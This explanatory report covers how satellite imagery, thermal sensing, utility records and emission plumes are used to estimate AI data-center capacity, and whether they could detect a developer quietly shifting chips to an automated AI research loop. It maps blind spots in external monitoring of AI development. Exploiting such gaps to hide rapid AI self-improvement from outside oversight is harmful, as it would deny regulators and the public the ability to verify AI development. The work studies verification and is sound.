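# Data-Center Power Draw and Satellite Monitoring as Signs of Intensified Internal AI Research

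## What an outsider can measure at an AI data center

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest use as much electricity as a city. A site drawing one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), uses enough to power around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of such sites. These sites need substations, generators and rows of chillers to power and cool the computers. Most of this equipment is outdoors, and the owners need permits for much of it. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about AI development from satellite images, heat, public filings and electricity records, without the developers' help.

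New construction is the easiest thing to follow in this way. It is less clear whether outsiders could tell if a developer built nothing and reassigned chips it already had. Suppose a company has several hundred thousand chips, most of them used to answer customers' requests. Over a few weeks, without announcing it, the company moves a large share of those chips to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code and using software tools. The agents work on improving the company's next models.

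### The research loop and the problem of fixed hardware

In a research loop, AI agents propose, code, run and analyse experiments meant to improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of research. Many writers call this "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that some use the phrase for any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential or fully autonomous. The term "research loop" covers feedback of any strength.

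Parts of such a loop already run inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work the company's researchers delegate to agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output, and people still set the priorities.

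The software-only intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that a complete loop could lead to runaway progress through better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes fixed hardware and examines whether software alone could keep the loop accelerating. "Software" here covers model architectures, training methods, data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. It estimates that once AI matches human experts at this research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's present chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

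Whether the loop would keep accelerating is disputed. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress accelerates only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited historical data and a simplified model.

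A second objection is that researchers need chips to supply the compute (computing power) for testing their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace research compute. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, as Chan and colleagues read the available data, a software-only explosion is not possible. If small experiments predict well enough what will work at full scale, it may be possible.

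This dispute also affects what outsiders could see. If the loop needed ever larger experiments, its owner would be under pressure to buy chips and put up buildings, and the construction would be visible. But the loop might never outgrow its original site if small experiments were enough.

AI research that speeds up on fixed hardware would be hard for an outsider to detect, because most outside evidence about AI development is evidence of hardware being added. An observer would see no cleared land, new chillers or permit applications. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately. Forethought warns that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power outdated for the leading developers, and Chan and colleagues write that substantial automation could occur without external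 visibility. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies.

### From the grid to the air

A data center gets its electricity from the public grid, from generators on site, or from both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own natural gas turbines and connect to the grid as it grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Engineers call on-site supply behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the utility's meter. Grid power arrives through a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switches that lowers the voltage. Diesel generators supply backup power when the main supply fails. US air-pollution rules effectively limit them to this role, because a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach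 the threshold for major permitting requirements within a few hours of running.

Inside the buildings, cables carry power to racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and uses over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. The chips do no mechanical work, so practically all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove as fast as the chips produce it.

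Fans cannot remove enough heat from chips packed this densely, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Some sites then use chillers and evaporative towers, where part of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Others use air-cooled chillers, which draw outside air across refrigerator coils. Both kinds of equipment need contact with the open air, so a large AI site is hard to hide from a satellite.

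### Power, energy and PUE

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, while megawatt-hours (MWh) measure energy, the total electricity the site uses over a period. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. It would use the same amount by drawing 200 MW for twelve hours and nothing for the rest of the day, so a daily or monthly total does not show how the power varied.

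Only part of a data center's power goes to servers and networking equipment. This part is called IT power, and the rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. If the 100 MW site has a PUE of 1.25, its IT power is 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW, and the other 20 MW is overhead.

An outsider who knows a site's total power usually has to guess its PUE, which varies widely. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, or 1.36 when weighted by facility size. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports 1.09 across the company's large sites. A site drawing 100 MW in total would have about 66 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.52 and about 92 MW at 1.09.

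PUE also varies with the weather. At Google's campus in Storey County, Nevada, it was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third. The same computing would have needed about 12 percent more electricity in the summer quarter. An observer who saw only the total could mistake the effect of hot weather for an increase in computing.

The chips themselves use an even smaller share of the site's power. For a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation, Epoch AI estimates that the servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, all IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility needs 1.4 times the IT power. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.44 watts at the site for each watt used by a GPU, so the GPUs use about 41 percent of the total. If a new kind of work made the GPUs draw 10 percent less power and nothing else changed, the site's total would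 fall by only about 4 percent. In practice, cooling power would also fall somewhat, but the total change would still be smaller than Storey County's difference between winter and summer.

### Capacity, load and workload

Outsiders can gather evidence to answer three separate questions about a data center, but people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Capacity is the most power a data center is designed to use, in MW or GW. Analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing performance. Load is the power the site draws at a given time. Workload is what the chips are computing, such as training a new model or answering customers. Capacity changes as builders finish new halls, while load can change within an hour and workload can change with a command from an engineer.

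The main sources of evidence differ in which of these they can address, even before any allowance for error.

| Source | Capacity | Load | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | Yes, from cooling units, generators and substations | Hardly, beyond whether a building looks finished | No |
| Thermal images | Only as a check on other estimates | Yes, since heat output follows power use | No |
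| Permits and utility filings | Yes, often as planned, not as built | Only where they report actual consumption | Only if the company states it |
| Electricity meters | A lower limit, from the highest reading | Yes, directly | Perhaps, if readings are frequent enough to show a pattern |

A photograph of a data center's chillers shows how much heat they could remove, and a thermal image can help show that they are removing some. Neither can distinguish power used for experiments from power used to answer customers' questions, because both uses produce the same warm air. An electricity meter measures the computing more directly, but a utility's meter misses any power the site generates itself.

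AI developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or what portion they use. One tenant could shift from serving to research while another shifts from research to serving.

OpenAI has published a case in which the work assigned to its GPUs changed a great deal while the total number assigned barely changed. In August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers reassigned many of those chips, and the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent,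 which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures, from the company's internal records, are for assigned chips, which can sit idle, and not for electricity use. Someone who could only count the chips in use would have seen little sign of the change.

### Training, inference and rollouts

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and work backwards through the network to find a small correction for each weight. Then they repeat this with new examples. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent training run for a leading language model at around 10^26 calculations.

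Inference runs a model without changing its weights. The chips first process the whole prompt (prefill), then generate the answer piece by piece (decoding). Running inference on customers' prompts is called serving. By Ostrovsky's figures, one reply takes about 10^14 calculations, so a large training run involves about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

Reinforcement learning combines the two. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into three phases. In the rollout phase, the model attempts each problem in a batch one or more times. In the evaluation phase, other models score the attempts, though some systems use fixed rules or software tests instead. In the update phase, the chips use the scores to adjust the weights, and the system copies the new weights to the machines that generate the next batch of attempts.

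Much of this form of training is therefore inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements in which generating attempts, or rollouts, took from roughly 70 to over 90 percent of each step's time, and adds new measurements of 49 and 58 percent. These figures apply to systems that wait for all the attempts to finish before updating the model. Other systems generate attempts and update the model at the same time on separate groups of chips, as *ReFlow* (2026) explains, so a single site may be doing both at any moment.

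A research loop uses both training and inference. An agent runs inference when it proposes an experiment, writes its code or reads its results. The experiments include training runs of many sizes, reinforcement learning with its rollouts, and evaluations, which are also inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the very large runs that produce finished models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, they put the share at 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The estimates have wide error bars and measure money rather than computation. But at all three companies most of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, so an observer who watched only for a giant training run would miss most of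 the research.

The agents' share of the work is even harder to distinguish from ordinary business, because a chip does the same kind of computation for a company's own agent as for a paying customer's. Rollouts use the same inference software as serving but look somewhat less like it, because the system sends out prompts in large batches and, if the training update has to wait for every attempt, some chips sit idle until the longest ones finish.

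## How optical satellite images and public trackers estimate capacity

Public estimates of data-center capacity usually start from optical satellite images, which are photographs of the ground taken in daylight. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Its analysts count and measure the equipment around each building, estimate the power of the computers inside, and then estimate how many chips that power could support, with each step adding some error.

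### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. After reading that some of these were in Madison County, the analysts looked over images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. When they can't find a site in the images, they search permits and other documents for an address. They find some sites by accident, such as an Amazon site and a Microsoft site they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

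Finding a site from images alone is harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even a very large data center can look too generic to identify if nobody knows its location, and that smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more optimistic, estimating that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW.

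From above, the main hall of a data center is a large, flat-roofed building that could easily be a warehouse or a factory. Analysts look for three kinds of equipment around it:

- Cooling equipment stands beside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers are large blocks with a few wide fans on top, while air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans.
- Backup generators are narrow rectangular units in regular rows along the building. They have no fans on top, which helps to tell them apart from chillers.
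- A substation in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China and in hot, dry countries it may be inside a building of its own.

A single feature can mislead, since a substation next to a data center may serve other customers. A building that looks like a data center but has only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

The image resolution an analyst needs depends on the step in estimating capacity. Resolution is the ground distance that one side of a pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

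| Step | What the analyst looks for | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dating the construction | Cleared land, new buildings, finished roofs | About 10 m, free from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites |
| Recognising a data center | Cooling units, generators, substations | 50 cm or finer |
| Estimating its capacity | The number and width of the fans | 30 cm or finer |

At 30 cm resolution, a cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres wide spans about 18 pixels, enough to count and measure it. At 10-metre resolution, the fan is smaller than one pixel.

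### From fans to megawatts

The size of a data center's cooling system indicates how much power its designers expected to turn into heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found strong statistical relationships between a unit's cooling capacity and the features a satellite can see: the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area. It uses separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

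IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must remove along with the computers' heat. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. It tends to be slightly higher than average PUE because of hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. With these defaults, it estimates the total capacity of a building with 100 MW of IT power at 120 MW if a hyperscaler owns it and 140 MW otherwise.

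Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first part of this chain. In an image of one building, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document listed the capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually converts three gallons per minute to one cooling-tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permit's figure is therefore 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the estimate from the image.

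This match confirms the towers' rated capacity but not the power of the computers. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would correspond to roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building at the site. Spare towers could explain some of the difference, since operators often install extra cooling to keep the computers running during repairs. The towers may also run under conditions different from those assumed in their rating.

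All the quantities in the two formulas describe installed equipment or standard ratios, so moving chips from serving to research would not change the estimate.

### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Epoch AI can then work out the IT power from the chips, and it trusts this result more than one from the cooling units. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

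Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the server overhead is 1.53 and the IT overhead is 1.14, as given earlier. Multiplying them gives about 1.74, which Epoch AI also applies to other manufacturers' servers. If each chip used 1 kW, a building with 100 MW of IT power could support about 57,000 chips (100,000 ÷ 1.74).

To express these chips as H100-equivalents, the analysts multiply their number by the peak speed of one chip in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training. They then divide by the speed of an H100:

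H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is half the speed on Nvidia's data sheet, because the advertised speed assumes a shortcut that most AI work does not use. If each of the 57,000 chips in the example were twice as fast as an H100, the building would hold about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellite images can't show what kind of chip a data center uses. Epoch AI infers the type from the data center's owner and opening date. It uses a separate database of which companies bought which chips, and assumes companies install chips about three months after buying them. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips, and for a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

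These assumptions greatly affect the result. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to each of the five existing and expected buildings at Omaha. But it estimates that the first building adds 40,000 H100-equivalents, the third adds 111,000, and the fifth, expected in 2028, adds 401,000. The roughly tenfold difference between the first and fifth arises because newer chips do more computing per watt. If Google replaced the old chips in the first building with new ones, the site's computing capacity could rise substantially while the building looked the same from above.

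Trackers fill some of the gaps with company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in which Epoch AI counted 110,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs as operational. The analysts relied on seeing turbines that looked connected, with little construction around them, and on earlier posts by Elon Musk.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that value. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are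 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means a true value between about 71 and 140 MW, and one estimate in five would be further off. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on its operating conditions, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

Independent evidence can narrow the range of capacity estimates. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. The highest, 190 MW, is 37 percent above the lowest, 139 MW. Epoch's analysts judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

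The estimate for the first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), has a wider range. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations put its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. The substations gave a closer estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one of them, and the study inferred another 150 MW from a newer one nearby that looked about the same size. This matched the utility's announcement that it would supply an additional 150 MW through a new substation. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so this is not a fully independent test of the method.

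Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave 1.5 GW. The analysts rejected this as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A similar mistake that inflated the estimate by only 50 percent would be harder to notice.

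Even the smaller of these errors are much larger than the changes a new workload might cause. In the earlier example, a 10 percent fall in GPU power lowered a site's total by about 4 percent. A method with a typical error of tens of percent could not detect such a change, even if it measured load instead of capacity.

### Construction and company announcements

Optical images are much better at showing whether a company is building what it announced. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, by comparing the developer's announcements with images from May 2024 to November 2025. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, for a total of 100 MW.

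Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which a sharper image a month later showed was the start of a road.

The next announcement was less accurate. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground to the east. The study concluded that the builders could not have completed the steel by 21 April. In an image from 22 August, the metal framework was nearing completion, but the eastern end of the main building still had none. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

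The opening date also moved back. In October 2024, Khazna expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The April 2025 announcement gave December 2026 for completion of the "initial project phase", which the study describes as much more realistic given the progress in the images. An outsider who relied on the first announcement would have counted 100 MW of working capacity more than a year too early.

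Images can also reveal that a company has installed more equipment than it has permission for. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site, where the authorities had offered permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. According to the study, a sharp satellite image could also have revealed the original 35.

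From these cases, the study concludes that optical images are generally better for tracking construction than for tracking activity afterwards. Construction changes large areas of land over months, so a few images, even old ones, are enough to follow it. A finished data center changes very little on the outside. The study found that vehicles might be the only visible sign of activity, and they indicate only that staff are probably there.

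The study reports that in late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They said it was difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from the images. According to the study, images are still valuable for independently checking visible equipment and construction and for making broad estimates of capacity, even though a satellite cannot see GPUs or anything else indoors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, shared some of the doubt and expected tracking the chips themselves to be more reliable than looking for data centers.

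Satellite images still do not reveal the type of chip at a site, as Heim and Pilz argued. Epoch AI has since published chip estimates for dozens of sites, but the type of chip in those estimates usually comes from sales data and assumptions about timing. Heim and Pilz's objection about power consumption has held up best. The Federation of American Scientists itself describes measurements from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not exact measurements of the energy a site uses in operation.

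### Signs that a site is running

Without a thermal image, which records heat directly, analysts often infer that a building has started operating from how long ago it was completed. Epoch AI counted the first building at Omaha as operational six months after the roof was finished and five months after the equipment around it looked complete. It dated the opening of the third building to 30 June 2026 because an image from mid-May showed little construction work left to do.

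In some images, the cooling fans provide more direct evidence. Many imaging satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan blade moves between recordings and leaves coloured marks in the combined picture that a still blade would not. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such marks on many of the fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings with a combined IT power of 133 MW are operational.

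Water vapour from cooling towers is another sign that a data center is in operation. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* cites visible steam as clear evidence that two buildings were running. A lack of visible vapour is weaker evidence that a building is idle, because whether vapour condenses into a visible cloud depends on the air's temperature and humidity.

A turning fan shows that the cooling system is on, but not how hard the computers are working. The image captures only an instant, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst cannot determine the fan's speed. Even a visible speed would depend on the weather as well as the computers. Epoch AI uses fan movement only to decide whether a building is open. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts the first building at a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, at its full 42 MW of IT power from the day an image showed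 some of its fans moving.

Air pollution can reveal more about load at sites that burn gas for their electricity. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the power plant that supplies SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. A single hourly reading is too noisy to show the plant clearly, and each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the researchers rotated the images to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. TEMPO's figures for seven power plants with chimney monitors were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers used those plants to correct their results.

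The first detectable plume appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour. By August 2026 the rate had reached about 1,250 ± 235. Emissions rose more slowly than installed turbine capacity. Gauld and colleagues interpret this as a sign that only part of the fleet was running, which is evidence about load that photographs of the turbines could not provide.

These two readings have errors of 42 and 19 percent, so they could not show a 10 percent change in the site's power over two weeks. Emissions also depend on which turbines are running, because in late July only 14 of the 69 had equipment to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. If the plant met the limits in its permit for permanent turbines, it would emit about 47 kilograms per hour, which Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect. The method therefore works only at sites with large gas turbines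 and weak pollution controls.

### What the trackers miss

Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI puts the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the share depends on an estimate of all the AI chips in the world as well as estimates for individual sites.

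Some of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is in data centers below 100 MW, which are less likely to appear in the news but may add up to a large amount of computing. The database also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. This is sensible for a database about new construction, but a company that reassigned existing chips to research could be using some of those older buildings.

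Epoch AI's cooling model also does not cover the standard data centers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Epoch AI's figures for the sites it covers can be months out of date. Recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and clouds can hide a site when the satellite passes. Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha rely on five high-resolution images of a project that began in 2021. When it updated the entry in September 2026, the latest image was almost four months old.

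Trackers' capacity estimates change in jumps. One version of Epoch AI's overview lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. A later version, with three more sites in the database, lists it at 1,246 MW and 1.48 million. The 300 MW difference is a change in the estimated capacity that SpaceXAI had installed, and it doesn't measure how quickly the site's load rose.

These jumps also affect comparisons between sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report that put Huawei's Horinger data center at just 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 percent of the earlier figure for Colossus 2 but only 5.5 percent of the later one. Horinger's IT power of 170 MW is a larger share, about 14 percent of the later power figure for Colossus 2, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing per watt.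 The report also shows how much an estimate can depend on information from the ground. Epoch AI counts only the zones with enough cooling for AI, and it assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the wider area.

When a site is complete, its entry can stay the same for a long time. Epoch AI's *Google Waltham Cross* used a new high-resolution image to confirm that the capacity of a Google data center in England had not changed since September 2025. The amount and purpose of the computing there could have changed many times in between. Epoch AI notes that data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For the 99 sites together, that is about 12 to 16 GW. A single site's use could move between 60 and 80 percent without any change to its listed capacity.

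The user's identity is often uncertain too. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but marks Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, only as a "speculative" user. When an AI developer rents from a cloud company, the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

Commercial trackers track more facilities. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 6,000 of them, to cloud companies, chip manufacturers and investors. The model combines satellite images with property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and data on chip shipments, and uses computer vision to read the images faster. Customers receive updates every quarter.

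Trackers can disagree widely, even about how much capacity is under construction. Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 GW of the US capacity due in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis disputes this, saying its own model, trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, shows more than that for the two largest hyperscalers alone.

SemiAnalysis also advertises a building-by-building split of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and inference, which Epoch AI does not attempt. None of the types of evidence SemiAnalysis lists records what a chip is computing, so the split probably rests partly on what the firm knows or assumes about each company's plans for a building. The split would also be a poor guide to a research loop, which uses large amounts of both training and inference.

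## What thermal images add about whether a site is running

Optical images can show that a data center is finished, but they reveal little about how much power it is drawing. Thermal images don't measure that power directly either. Almost all of it becomes heat, but thermal satellites record surface temperatures, and most of a data center's heat leaves without making any outdoor surface very hot.

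### From infrared radiation to temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it gets hotter:

radiated power per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

The temperature is in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that compares the heat a material radiates with what a perfect radiator would give off at the same temperature. A surface with an emissivity close to 1 gives off about 420 watts per square metre at 20 °C and about 510 at 35 °C.

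A thermal camera in orbit records the infrared radiation that a surface emits, at wavelengths that the atmosphere lets through. Analysts correct for what the atmosphere absorbs, assume an emissivity for the surface, and calculate its temperature. The method works at night, when sunlight no longer heats the roofs, but not through clouds.

An error of 0.02 in the assumed emissivity changes the calculated temperature by about 1 °C. Bare metal, which covers much of a data center's outdoor equipment, radiates far less than concrete or soil at the same temperature. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* shows a night-time test image of docks at Birkenhead, England, in which some buildings look dark, probably because their metal roofs have low emissivity rather than because they are cold.

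A bigger problem is that these cameras barely detect the hot air rising from a chiller, because air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths they use. They mainly record the fans, grilles and casings that the air has warmed.

Suppose a 100 MW site has 10,000 square metres of air-cooled equipment, with surfaces at 35 °C on a night when the surroundings are at 20 °C. Even with an emissivity of 1, those surfaces would radiate only about 92 watts per square metre more than their surroundings, or 0.9 MW in total. The other 99 percent of the heat would leave in the moving air. To radiate all 100 MW, the equipment would have to be at about 380 °C.

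Evaporative cooling also hides heat, because turning a litre of water into vapour absorbs about 0.68 kWh without raising the water's temperature. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a range of 0.09 to 1.80 litres of water per kWh for hyperscale sites. If all that water evaporated, it would carry away about 6 percent of the computers' heat at the bottom of the range and all of it at the top.

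### Public sensors and commercial ones

Landsat 8 and 9 are US government satellites that map all of Earth's land. ECOSTRESS is a NASA thermal instrument on the International Space Station. SatVu is a British company that sells much sharper thermal images.

| Sensor | Resolution | Time between images | Temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 8 days with both satellites | About 1–2 °C |
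| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | Typically 1–5 days, at varying hours | About 1 °C |
| SatVu | 3.5 m | On request, with 20 visits a day planned for the full constellation | No figure in eoPortal's specifications |

The errors in the table are for the final surface temperature. Landsat and ECOSTRESS can detect differences of about a tenth of a degree within an image, but uncertainty about the atmosphere and emissivity adds much more error when analysts compare images from different days.

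A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square metres, the same area as all the cooling equipment in the 100 MW example. But cooling units stand in strips along walls or across roofs, so each pixel mixes their heat with that of gravel, roofing and parked cars. *30-meter Land Surface Temperature from Landsat via Progressive Self-Training Downscaling* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns Landsat data into sharper maps, but the extra detail is estimated rather than measured. Landsat also usually passes in mid-morning, when the sun is already warming the roofs. ECOSTRESS can take images at night, though two of its images may come from quite different hours.

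A SatVu pixel covers about 12 square metres, a smaller area than many cooling units, so the images can distinguish a row of working chillers from an idle row beside it. SatVu's goal of 20 visits a day is for a future constellation, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

### What SatVu has shown

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine, a data center whose computers earn cryptocurrency, in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat on rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and the company says the pattern makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu did not name the mine, but Rockdale is home to the 700 MW Riot Platforms mine, according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

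The image was about two years old when SatVu described it as showing "near-real-time activity". HotSat-1, the satellite that took it, launched in June 2023 and failed that December.

The company also says such images reveal how energy use shifts over time. The Rockdale release offers no numbers to support this claim, such as temperatures or the mine's load when the satellite passed, and no formula for converting heat into megawatts. To establish such a formula, SatVu would need images of a site at several known loads and in different weather, and would then have to test how well the formula predicted loads not used to derive it.

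SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026. In May, *First light, real insight* (SatVu, 2026) presented its first images, which show two oil refineries and a liquefied natural gas plant. The satellite recorded heat at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. This is good evidence that a thermal image can reveal a restart. In a caption, SatVu also describes the Gorgon gas plant in Australia as running at "50% operational capacity", but does not explain how it got the figure. SatVu may have counted hot and cold units, which would be easier than measuring how hard each unit was working.

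SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite began commercial service in July. Martin (2026), in *SatVu's HotSat-2 Commercial Operations Begin*, a notice from one of SatVu's investors, sums up what customers can learn about a site as "is it on or off, hot or not".

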